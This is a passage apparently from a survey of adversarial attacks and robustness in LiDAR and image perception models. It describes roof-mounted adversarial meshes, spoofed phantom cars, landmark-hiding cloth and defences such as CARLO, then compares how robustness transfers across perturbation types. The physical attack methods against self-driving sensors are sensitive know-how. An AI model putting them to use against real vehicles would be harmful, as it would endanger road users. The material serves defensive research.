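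A pulse normally stops at the first solid surface, so an object hides whatever is behind it. Because the angles between pulses are fixed, a distant car returns far fewer points than a near one.

*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) divides physical attacks mainly into adversarial objects and spoofing. An adversarial object changes where the sensor's laser pulses land, but every point it produces is a real reflection. A spoofing device detects the pulses and fires its own laser back after a chosen delay, and the sensor mistakes this light for a reflection. Each extra 10 nanoseconds of delay moves the false point 1.5 m further away. Some newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses, which makes spoofing harder.

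Ordinary sensor noise also moves, removes and adds points, but not in a pattern chosen to mislead the detector. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) simulates jitter by shifting every coordinate at random, with a standard deviation of about 6 cm, and simulates missing beams by deleting points from 32 of the sensor's beams. In its worst-case tests, shifts of at most 10 cm lowered the mean average precision of PointPillars, a widely used detector, from 67.2% to 4.9%. When the most important 2% of points were deleted, eight detectors kept an average of 62.5% of their original precision. By contrast, the study deletes a random 5% of points as a defence.

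A real attacker could not produce all of these changes, because the sensor's angles are fixed and it can record points only along the paths of its pulses. The studies below therefore search over shapes or spoofed pulses instead of moving points freely.

### A mesh on the roof

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed an object that hides a car when someone puts it on the roof. They represented the object as a mesh, a closed surface made of triangles, and searched for one shape that would work on any car in any scene:

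1. Start with a sphere of 162 corner points and 320 triangles. Keep every corner within 0.7 m of the centre in each horizontal direction and 0.5 m vertically.
2. Fit a model of a car to the LiDAR points of a real one, to find the roof, and place the mesh there.
3. Work out which of the sensor's pulses would hit the mesh, and where, and add those points to the scan.
4. Run the detector and measure its confidence in every box that overlaps the car.
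5. Move the corners of the mesh so as to lower that confidence, and repeat with other cars.

Step 5 needs a gradient from the detector's confidence back to the corners of the mesh, which geometry provides. If the sensor is at the origin and a pulse travels in direction r, it hits the plane of a triangle at distance

$$t = \frac{n \cdot v}{n \cdot r}$$

where v is one corner of the triangle and n is perpendicular to its surface. Moving a corner slightly changes t smoothly, so the program can calculate how each corner affects each point. The formula holds only while the pulse keeps hitting the same triangle.

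The loss is

$$L = \sum_{y} -\text{IoU}(y^*, y)\,\log(1 - s_y) + \lambda L_{\text{lap}}$$

where s_y is the confidence of a proposed box y. IoU, the intersection of two boxes divided by their union, measures how well y fits the true box y*. The sum covers all the plausible boxes, because suppressing only the best one would let the next best take its place. L_lap penalises jagged surfaces.

Some detectors first turn the points into a grid of occupied and empty cells, which blocks the gradient. For these, the team used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of 16 meshes and makes new ones by mixing and slightly altering old ones. The genetic algorithm and the gradient-based method worked about equally well on a detector that allowed both.

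An attack counted as successful if the detector had found the car before the attack but no longer drew a box around it with an IoU above 0.7. On KITTI, a public driving dataset, the success rate was 77.3% for the PIXOR detector, 57.5% for PointPillars and 32.3% for PointRCNN. Tu and colleagues suggest that PointRCNN was more robust because it proposes a box for every point, so a nearby car generates too many proposals for the attack to suppress.

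The original sphere had little effect, but ordinary objects sometimes hid the car from PIXOR even when unaltered. A couch did so in 23.3% of cases and a canoe in 26.9%. Moving their corners by at most 3 cm raised these rates to 68.6% and 59.5%, and a separate classifier still recognised the objects.

### Random objects did most of the work

The team then retrained PIXOR in two ways. The simpler method put a randomly shaped object on one car in each training scene. The other was adversarial training. Optimising a new mesh for every detector update would take too long, so this method alternated one update of the mesh with one update of the detector, and replaced the mesh with a new random one every 30 steps. The table gives attack success in per cent, with average precision on ordinary scans in the last column.

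| Training | Free shape | Couch | Canoe | Cabinet | Bike | Clean precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.3 | 68.6 | 59.5 | 54.1 | 32.4 | 74.37 |
| Random objects | 14.4 | 12.4 | 19.6 | 7.3 | 14.0 | 74.92 |
| Adversarial | 10.8 | 5.6 | 18.7 | 5.3 | 11.4 | 73.97 |

The free-shape column is an adaptive test, because the team optimised a new mesh against each retrained detector, and this makes the defence one of the more convincing in driving. But training with random objects alone achieved about 95% of the reduction, with no loss of clean precision. The original training data rarely included cars with anything on the roof, which seems to explain most of the detector's weakness. In the steering experiments, too, training on varied random examples worked nearly as well as searching for the worst case.

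The training also protected against furniture and bicycles, although it used only random or optimised shapes. It is unclear from the paper whether the team re-optimised these objects for the retrained detectors. The canoe remained the most effective object, perhaps because it was 3.5 m long, twice the length of any other.

All the test objects sat on the roof of a car, so the results don't show whether the protection extends to objects elsewhere, false points or snow. The remaining attack success rates may also be underestimates. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) reports a new object attack that clearly outperformed an earlier one on several KITTI detectors.

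### Adding a camera

Many cars combine LiDAR with cameras in the hope that one sensor will detect what the other misses. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) extended the roof attack to a detector that uses both. They gave the mesh a coloured surface and simulated its appearance in both the camera and LiDAR data, so that the two matched the same physical object. The detector, MMF, extracts features from the camera image, projects them into three-dimensional space and combines them with the LiDAR features.

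An attack succeeded if it hid a car from the detector or made the detector report a car that wasn't there. On XENITH, a dataset with 77,818 vehicle examples, an object optimised against both the image and LiDAR branches of the detector succeeded 49.76% of the time. The success rate was 49.59% when the object was optimised against only the image branch and 15.33% when it was optimised against only the LiDAR branch. Attacks on a detector without a camera succeeded 32.60% of the time. Adding the camera therefore made the LiDAR branch harder to exploit but gave the attacker an easier target in the image branch.

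To defend the detector, the team kept one adversarial object throughout training and updated it five times for every update of the detector. This cut the overall attack success rate from 49.76% to 14.97% and lowered average precision on clean data by only 0.5%. Adding feature denoising, which uses extra layers to smooth the internal image features, brought the rate down to 10.82%. The paper describes this reduction as 5%, but it is closer to four percentage points.

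The combined defence worked much better against missed cars than against false ones. The share of attacks that hid the car fell from 43.15% to 3.57%, but the share that created a false car fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%. For comparison, random objects created false cars 4.15% of the time on the undefended detector.

Tu and colleagues attribute the remaining false cars partly to how the detector combines its sensors. Two objects can be almost next to each other in the image but 50 m apart on the road. If the projection between the image and the LiDAR points is a few pixels off, features from the roof object are attached to points far behind it. Small errors are hard to avoid because the camera takes its picture in an instant while the LiDAR unit is still turning. Adversarial training changes the network's weights, so it doesn't correct the projection.

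They also warn that adversarial training is specific to its threat model and may not generalise to unseen perturbations, but they didn't test this. They evaluated their defence only against their own roof attack on XENITH, not against spoofed points, bad weather or objects in other positions. They also didn't train a detector on random coloured objects, although the roof study suggests that doing so might have achieved much of the gain.

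### A phantom car made of sixty points

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied spoofing attacks that make a self-driving car detect a nonexistent car 5 to 8 m ahead, which could cause it to brake hard. Their equipment could inject at most 200 points, within a horizontal angle of 10°. A real car at that distance returns about 2,000 points across about 15°, but 60 false points were often enough to cause a false detection.

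The reason is that detectors learn to recognise cars from very few points, since real cars sometimes return only a few when they are far away or partly behind something else. To test this explanation, the team took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones and moved them to just in front of the sensor, with nothing in between. All three detectors tested still reported every car, almost always with nearly the same confidence. An attacker can therefore fool a detector by replaying the points of a half-hidden car, without knowing anything about the detector. This attack succeeded about 80% of the time.

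Retraining on such attacks hardly helped. The team prepared 100 new sets of 60 points and added two of these sets to each training scene. Attack success fell from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN, but average precision on the hardest category of real cars, which includes heavily occluded ones, dropped by more than 10%.

The team prepared the false points in advance, so this wasn't full adversarial training, but a stronger search would probably not have solved the problem. Training with objects on the roof doesn't conflict with the ordinary data, because a car with a couch on its roof is still a car. But the 60 false points look just like a real half-hidden car unless the detector also checks whether anything is hiding it. A detector that judges mainly from the points inside the box has to accept both the false points and the real car, or reject both.

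### Checking for occlusion and density

Sun and colleagues therefore built a defence, CARLO, that checks each detected car against the physics of the sensor. Its quicker test counts the pulses that passed through the box and hit something behind it:

$$g = \frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{all points in the directions the box covers}}$$

Suppose the detector reports a car 6 m away, and 2,000 pulses travel towards it. If 60 produce false points inside the box and the other 1,940 return from the road and buildings behind it, g is 0.97. A real car would stop most of the pulses, so g would be much lower. When this test is inconclusive, CARLO divides the box into small cells and calculates the share of cells that pulses have passed through unobstructed. The first test takes about 5 milliseconds per car and the second about 100, but CARLO averages 8.5 because it seldom needs the second.

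CARLO lowered the average success rate of the spoofing attack to 5.5% without reducing the detectors' precision on real cars. A second defence, SVF, builds the physics of occlusion into the network. It first processes the scan from the sensor's viewpoint, where a hidden car appears right next to whatever is hiding it, and scores how likely each point is to belong to a car. The detector then uses these scores as additional input. SVF lowered the average success rate to 2.3%, but reduced precision on moderately difficult cars by two to three points.

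Such a check should carry over to new attacks more easily than training on examples, because it doesn't depend on the exact arrangement of the false points. Any phantom that lets most of the pulses through will fail it, whichever detector the attacker was trying to fool. Some direct evidence comes from testing CARLO on Adv-LiDAR, an attack that optimises the false points against a particular detector. The team had set CARLO's thresholds using real cars and 600 computer-generated phantoms, and it cut the attack's success rate from over 95% to below 5%.

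The team also tried adaptive attacks on both defences, without success. Against CARLO, they tried to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less empty space. But their search could only rotate the false points around the sensor and change their distance from it, which barely affects the size of the box. A search that rearranged individual points might do better.

Sun and colleagues concede that an attacker who can inject around 1,500 points could produce a phantom that no such check can distinguish from a real car. Later hardware can inject more than that. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, cite one laser attack that injects up to 4,200 points and another attack that injects 16,000 through electromagnetic interference. Attackers still have to put the points in the right places, but they can now inject enough of them for a convincing phantom.

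CARLO also checks only the boxes that a detector has already drawn. It can reject a phantom but can't restore a real car that the detector has missed, so it offers no protection against the roof object. That object is also solid, so its points are consistent with the laws of occlusion.

### Hiding landmarks from a car's positioning system

Self-driving cars also use LiDAR to work out where they are. A registration network compares two scans, finds matching features such as the corner of a wall, and calculates how the car has moved between them. *DisorientLiDAR* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacked three such networks by hiding the features they relied on most. The attacker uses a copy of the network to find the most important regions that a person could reach, then hides them behind cloth that absorbs more than 95% of the sensor's infrared light. The LiDAR then records almost nothing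 there.

GeoTransformer was the most resistant of the three networks. In simulations on KITTI, it aligned 94.4% of scan pairs to within 0.5° and 0.3 m without the attack, and 78.9% under the strongest version of the attack. In a road test, covering a single region raised its position error for one pair of scans from 0.13 m to 5.95 m.

Lao and colleagues then fine-tuned the three networks on 200 to 1,000 attacked samples, each with five hidden regions 2.1 m wide. All three recovered much of their accuracy. GeoTransformer gained little from more than 200 samples, while the other two came close to their original success rates with 1,000.

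They report results only for their own region-hiding attack, not for false points, snow or sensor noise. They also simulated two other versions of the attack, one hiding random regions and the other hiding the least important ones, but they don't report how the retrained networks handled those. It is also unclear whether they chose new regions to hide after retraining. A network that has learned to do without one wall may depend on another, which an attacker could hide instead.

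Some of the recovery may have come simply from extra training, as with the stop-sign detectors. After training with 1,000 attacked samples, one network, HRegNet, had a lower position error under attack than the original network had without an attack.

### Recent tests across LiDAR attacks

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a LiDAR detector on one attack and published results for how it performs against another attack, or under weather or sensor noise. According to *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), earlier benchmarks tend to cover either adversarial attacks or natural corruptions, and often only one kind of task. The 2022 robustness study has most of what such an experiment needs, because it trains detectors separately against moved, removed and added points, and simulates jitter, snow, missing beams and interference between sensors on the same dataset.

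*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found recent models as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as older ones. The ATLAS benchmark shows that a detector that resists one attack can be weak against another. It tests nine detectors on phantom cars made from real recordings, and on a removal attack, in which a device fires rapid pulses that stop the sensor from recording a real car. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the detectors, under the hardest version of a stationary phantom and under removal across a 60° sector.

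| Detector | Scans used | Clean precision | Phantom car | Removed car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32 | 77 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37 | 71 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45 | 59 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54 | 54 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50 | 50 |

Detectors that coped better with removal generally accepted more phantoms. Zhang and colleagues blame a common training method that copies cars from one scan and pastes them into others, often ignoring occlusion. If they are right, this method trains detectors to accept spoofed objects, because it inserts cars much as a spoofing attack does and labels them as real.

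The evidence for this is indirect. The team added a memory module to one detector, PHiM, to help it retain information about which parts of the scene were occupied. Across six settings, the success rate of removal attacks fell by an average of two percentage points, while that of phantom attacks rose by about as much. These results fit the explanation, but the team didn't test it by training a detector without pasted cars.

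The scoring could also produce part of the pattern. In both tests, a box counts only if its IoU with the target is at least 0.7. A detector that draws more accurate boxes will therefore get credit for finding more of the partly erased cars, but more of its boxes around phantoms will also count as successful attacks. Repeating the comparison with a looser threshold would show how much of the trade-off remains.

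## Why robustness to one perturbation may not carry over to another

The medical and driving experiments show that protection often fails to transfer, but rarely show why. For example, training a stop-sign detector against stickers made it worse against noise, but the two disturbances differed in kind and perhaps in strength, and nobody computed new attacks against the retrained detector. Researchers who work with ordinary photographs have run better-controlled comparisons. There is also a proof that, for one very simple task, no classifier can resist both small pixel noise and small shifts of the image.

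### Thirty-two attacks on one architecture

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, adversarially trained copies of ResNet-50 on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained each copy against one type of attack up to a chosen maximum size, then ran 32 attacks of five types on every copy, computing new attack images each time.

| Type | What the limit caps | Sizes tested |
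|---|---|---|
| L∞ | The change to each colour value | 1 to 32 grey levels |
| L2 | The square root of the summed squared changes | 150 to 4,800 |
| L1 | The sum of all the changes | 9,562.5 to 612,000 |
| JPEG | The change to each coefficient in which JPEG stores an image | 0.03125 to 1 |
| Elastic | How far pixels move, before smoothing | 0.25 to 16 pixels |

The elastic attack shifts pixels by small amounts that vary smoothly across the image, as if the photograph were printed on rubber and stretched. Within each attack type, each limit on the size of the perturbation is twice the previous one. Each attack was designed to make the network choose a specific wrong class, picked at random from the other 99. Testing used more search steps than training (50 against 10, or 100 against 30 for elastic attacks), so that a defence wouldn't look good merely because the search stopped early.

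Training against elastic attacks with a limit of 4 pixels or more generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of that size, but lowered it against all the other attacks. This is better evidence of harm than the sticker result because the attacks were adaptive and covered many sizes.

L2 training transferred better than L∞ training. It gave slightly less protection against L∞ attacks and more against every other type. Against the stronger half of the attacks, L2 training with a limit of 4,800 did about as well as or better than L∞ training, even when Kang and colleagues chose the best L∞ limit for each attack.

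A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 colour values. An L2 limit of 4,800 lets the attacker change all of them by about 12 grey levels, or a tenth of them by about 39. This limit therefore allows every L∞ change of up to 12 levels, along with many concentrated changes that an L∞ limit of 16 rules out. L2 training exposes the model to a wider range of changes, which probably accounts for much of its advantage.

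### Why one size of attack isn't enough

When a test uses a single attack size, the choice of size can determine whether protection seems to carry over. Protection seems to transfer if the attack is so weak that every network scores well, and seems not to if it is so strong that every network fails. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this problem by deliberately choosing mismatched ranges, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did in the full results.

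One proposal is to choose the range of perturbation sizes by its effects. At the smallest size, adversarial training should leave accuracy close to that of an ordinary network. At the largest, it should reduce accuracy substantially, or the altered images should confuse people. The harm from training against elastic deformations appeared only because the range included large ones.

Even a well-chosen range of attack sizes doesn't make the steps comparable across attack types, since doubling an L2 limit may strengthen an attack more than doubling an elastic one. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that don't depend on how sizes correspond between types. They also weren't confident that their search found the worst elastic deformations, so the accuracy they measured under elastic attacks may be too high. That doesn't undermine the finding that elastic training hurt performance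 against the other types.

By this standard, most of the applied studies provide little evidence on whether robustness transfers between perturbation types. The Louisiana driving study, for example, doesn't report the sizes of its gradient attacks.

### A proof for a toy task

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied an artificial task to see whether such conflicts can be unavoidable. Each "image" belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

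$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The strong feature x₀ usually equals the class. Each weak feature is a random number whose average is shifted slightly towards the class. With α = 2 and d = 400, the shift η is 0.1, so a single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time. But the sum of all 400 averages 40 for a positive image, with a standard deviation of 20, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

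Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.2. Lowering each weak feature of a positive image by 0.2 moves its average from +0.1 to −0.1. Their sum then averages −40, and a classifier that relies on that sum is right only 2.3% of the time. The same change lowers a strong feature value of 1 only to 0.8. A classifier that resists these changes therefore has to rely on the strong feature.

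A different attacker can change the features by a total of 2, concentrated in one feature or spread over several. He can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, but can lower the sum of the weak features by only 2, from an average of 40 to 38. To resist this attack, the classifier has to ignore the strong feature and add up the weak ones.

No cleverer classifier can escape the conflict:

1. Take a positive image and apply the noise. The weak features now look negative, while the strong one is still positive.
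2. Take a negative image and flip its strong feature. The strong feature is now positive, while the weak ones are still negative.
3. Both attacks have produced the same kind of image, with a positive strong feature and negative weak ones. If the classifier calls such images positive with probability p, it is right with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second.
4. The same argument applies with all the signs reversed.
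5. The accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and their average is 50%. A classifier that always gives the same answer does equally well.

The worst-case accuracies may be lower still, because step 5 considers only one specific attack of each type.

### Hiding the strong feature by moving it

For translations, Tramèr and Boneh change the task slightly. They arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and let the strong feature vary around +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1/α (0.5 in the example). An attacker who can shift the image by up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of N = 7 × 7 = 49 positions. Shifting the weak features does not help the attacker, because they all follow the same distribution.

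A classifier that reads the strong feature from its usual position will now often read a weak one instead. It can't easily find the strong feature at the other positions, because each normally holds a random number with a standard deviation of 1, so a value near +1 doesn't stand out. It does better to ignore all 49 positions and add up the weak features elsewhere, but small pixel noise can reverse those features.

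To turn this into a proof, Tramèr and Boneh model a translation as swapping the strong feature with a randomly chosen one of the N positions. The resulting image is statistically very close to one made only of weak features, whether the strong feature was originally positive or negative. The attacker can therefore go from a positive strong feature to this nearly featureless image, and from there, by a carefully chosen second swap, to something very close to an image with a negative strong feature. The two swaps together still move it to at most N positions. Translation thus does almost the same job as flipping the strong feature directly, and the five steps above go through with a small error:

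$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\text{noise}} + R_{\text{translation}}\right) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

With α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error rate of at most 8% under the noise, and another has an error rate of at most 5% under translation. Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that any single classifier must have an average error rate of at least about 42.5% over the two attacks.

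### What the proof doesn't show about scans

The result depends on assumptions that real images don't satisfy. It assumes that the weak features are independent once the class is known and all have the same distribution. It also assumes that the strong feature occupies one position, so it is easy to lose among its neighbours. In a scan, neighbouring pixels are closely related, and a tumour covers many of them. If the patient's position moves the tumour three pixels to the left in the image, it moves as a whole and remains easy to see. The proof doesn't imply that a network must choose between recognising a shifted tumour and resisting noise.

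The size of the attacks matters too. The noise limit of 2η is just large enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. Tramèr and Boneh show that when the noise limit is 1.5η, a suitable classifier can keep at least 65% accuracy against either the noise or a concentrated change of up to 3.

They acknowledge that their data are much simpler than real data and don't claim that the conflict is inevitable in practice, but they suggest that current networks learn superficial patterns that behave somewhat like the weak features. Mouton and colleagues' finding that faint patterns alone can support a diagnosis makes this plausible for medical images. But Jia and colleagues found little sign of the conflict in MRI reconstruction, where adding rotations and cut-out patches to the training barely reduced robustness to pixel attacks.

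### The conflict in trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on real images. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 4/255, an L1 limit of 2000/255, and shifts of up to 3 pixels combined with rotations of up to 30°.

| Training | L∞ attack | L1 attack | Shift and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| L∞ | 71.0 | 16.4 | about 9 |
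| L1 | 53.4 | 66.2 | – |
| Shift and rotation | 0.0 | – | about 83 |

Training on either pixel noise or movement gave almost no protection against the other, much as the toy task suggests. The two kinds of pixel attack, L1 and L∞, were less opposed. In the toy task, the accuracies under noise and under a concentrated change can't add up to more than 100%, but the corresponding accuracies for the L1-trained network add up to 119.6%. L1 training helped a lot against L∞ attacks, but L∞ training helped little against L1 attacks, so a transfer table needs to show both directions.

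Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on MNIST show that L∞ training gave the network of Mądry and colleagues little protection against L2 attacks, though it had seemed to resist them. They trained a network with the same design and method. Its accuracy was 78.1% under an L2 attack with PGD, but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predictions, not its gradients. When an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under each of three L2 attacks, accuracy was 11.3%, hardly better than the undefended network's 8.5%.

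The apparent transfer of robustness from L∞ to L2 attacks came from the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3, the L∞ training limit. An L2 attack can still change the network's answer by raising a few black pixels well above 0.3. But most MNIST pixels are black, and the gradient at a black pixel is almost zero, so PGD can't use it to find which pixels to raise. A defence can therefore seem to protect against a new type of attack only because it stops the usual gradient-based search from working.

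### From one random noise to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that training a network on one kind of random noise doesn't necessarily help it with another, though it should if networks learned a general ability to recognise objects despite noise. They trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs from 16 everyday categories, each network on one kind of distortion. The networks beat human observers on the distortions they had trained on.

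A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people. When a network was trained on all the distortions except one kind of noise, its accuracy on that noise was still only 11 to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

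Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a much more favourable result with Gaussian noise. They took a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it further on batches in which half the images were clean. Of the noise strengths they tried, a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 worked best.

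They then went a step further and searched for the most harmful noise. Ordinary adversarial training looks for a separate pattern for each image, but here a small second network learned a distribution of noise from which the program drew at random:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\left[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

θ stands for the classifier's weights and φ for those of the noise generator. The noise δ has a fixed L2 size, and the generator draws it independently at every pixel. To keep the classifier from forgetting earlier kinds of noise, Rusak and colleagues took part of each batch from older versions of the generator.

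The test was ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 random corruptions at five strengths. The table gives accuracy in per cent. AugMix is the augmentation method also used for comparison in the steering experiments.

| Training | Clean | All corruptions | Without noise corruptions | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 46 | 39 |
| Tuned Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 44 | 39 |
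| Learned noise | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 44 | 43 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 47 | 51 |
| L∞ adversarial training | 60.5 | 29.1 | 32.0 | 6 | 8 |

Gaussian training raised accuracy on impulse noise, a close relative of salt-and-pepper, from 24% to 57%. It also helped with blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study mainly to the far more severe noise that Geirhos and colleagues used. At the highest setting in that study, salt-and-pepper noise replaced 95% of the pixels. A network trained on such images may learn the peculiarities of the noise because so little of the photograph is left. Keeping half of each batch clean and starting from a pretrained network may also have helped, but the two studies don't separate these causes.

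The search made the network much more robust to noise but helped little against other corruptions. A freshly trained noise generator needed noise about three times as large to fool the network trained on learned noise as to fool the one trained on Gaussian noise. On corruptions other than noise, the search added only 0.6 points to a gain of 4.8. Random variation of the right strength produced most of the improvement there, as it had with objects on car roofs and distorted road images.

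In the last row of the table, ordinary adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy by about ten points on average and left it with almost none in fog and at low contrast. Rusak and colleagues see a conflict with Kang and colleagues, who found that adversarial training improved robustness to elastic and JPEG attacks. But both results can be right because, unlike those attacks, the elastic and JPEG corruptions in ImageNet-C are not optimised against the network.

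### Coarse and fine patterns

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for the losses on fog and contrast. In the Fourier description of an image, low-frequency waves represent broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves represent fine detail. Natural photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly across all frequencies.

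A network trained on noisy images learns to depend on coarse waves, the broad variations in brightness across a picture, because noise obscures the fine ones. If a coarse wave has a strength of 100 and a fine one a strength of 2, and noise changes each by about 5, only the coarse wave is still a useful guide to the content. Depending on coarse waves helps against noise, pixelation and many kinds of blur, which mostly affect fine detail. But fog adds a smooth haze, and reducing the contrast shrinks the strong coarse waves by the largest amount, so both disturb what the network depends on.

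Yin and colleagues tested this by adding a wave of a single frequency to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same L2 norm. The undefended network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. When they added random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the undefended network made less than half as many errors as either defended network.

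Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of random corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, shows the same division:

| Corruption | Undefended | Gaussian training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |
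| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 |

Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how one averages the results. Mean accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but a common alternative score, which divides the error on each corruption by the undefended network's error before averaging, got 8% worse. In fog, the error rate rose from 10% to 27%, which enters the second score as a near tripling. A carmaker whose cars used to cope well in fog might reasonably care more about that score.

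The explanation also applies to defences that blur or compress an image to remove an attack. Attacks on the undefended network contained relatively more fine detail than photographs do, but attacks on the adversarially trained network shifted towards coarse patterns. An attacker who adapts to the defence can use frequencies that the filter doesn't remove.

### Where the frequency explanation fails

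Robustness depends on more than a perturbation's frequency, so training on coarse noise may not protect against fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to individual coarse waves, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

One suggested reason is that a network can ignore fine detail but not coarse structure, which makes up most of the image. Another likely reason is that two disturbances can have equally strong waves and still look nothing alike, because the strengths don't specify where the crests lie. The phase attack on ultrasound images scrambled the positions of these crests.

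The losses aren't inevitable either. In an ImageNet experiment by Yin and colleagues, Gaussian training lowered accuracy by about ten points in fog and nine at low contrast. In the experiment by Rusak and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by two points in fog and not at all at low contrast, perhaps because half of their training images stayed clean. The expected gains didn't always appear. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested did worse than the undefended network on all three noise corruptions, where the explanation predicts an improvement.

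Variety in training can avoid much of the conflict. AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image transformations, averaged 86.1% on CIFAR-10-C and improved accuracy on fog and contrast as well as noise, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes. They also trained networks on every corruption but one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy improved for 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test this way, including a rise from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise. That is far better than the 11 to 14% that Geirhos and colleagues reported, but the training still included shot and speckle noise, which are similar to impulse noise.

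Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, used the gradient of a network's loss to measure which frequencies the network responds to. They found that the frequencies depend on the dataset, the architecture and the training method. A pattern of gains and losses on small photographs may therefore differ on MRI or with another network. Consistent with this, training on pixel noise helped one person detector and made another worse in Li and colleagues' 2025 experiments with printed patches.

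### Predictions for scans and road images

The heart MRI experiments only partly fit the frequency explanation. Training on worst-case pixel noise helped with the fine stripes from k-space spikes, as expected, but it didn't worsen performance on images with bias fields, which are coarse.

Training on bias fields made the network worse on spikes, which looks like the same conflict in reverse. But it clearly helped with bias fields, whereas training on fog noise had made a network worse in fog. This may be because the MRI training used smooth fields that multiply the image, as the test did, while fog noise shared only its frequencies with fog. If so, engineers who want protection against a particular artefact should copy how it arises, not just match its frequencies.

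The frequency explanation also suggests that the favourable averages from Mouton and colleagues and from the UniAD driving experiment may hide losses on contrast changes. Both teams tested contrast changes along with noise, so separate results for contrast would be the most useful check.

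## Training on several perturbation types at once

A hospital or carmaker that expects several disturbances can train one network on all of them. Examples include the stop-sign detector trained on a mixture of attacks, the joint pixel and spatial training for MRI reconstruction, and the chained transformations for heart segmentation. Because one network has to handle every disturbance, it may protect less well against each than a network trained on that disturbance alone. It may also fail to protect against disturbances left out of training.

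### The worst attack or all of them

Tramèr and Boneh extended the min-max problem to n perturbation sets, S₁ to Sₙ, in two ways. The max strategy trains on whichever attack raises the loss most for each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The average strategy trains on all of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

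Suppose a scan has a loss of 0.2 under the worst bias field and 2.0 under the worst pixel noise. For that scan, the max strategy trains only on the pixel noise, while the average strategy trains on both, with a mean loss of 1.1.

Scoring involves the same choice. Union accuracy, the stricter score, is the share of images a network still classifies correctly when an attacker can pick the more effective attack for each image. If the network is right on 70% of images under each of two attacks, its union accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how many images fool it under both attacks.

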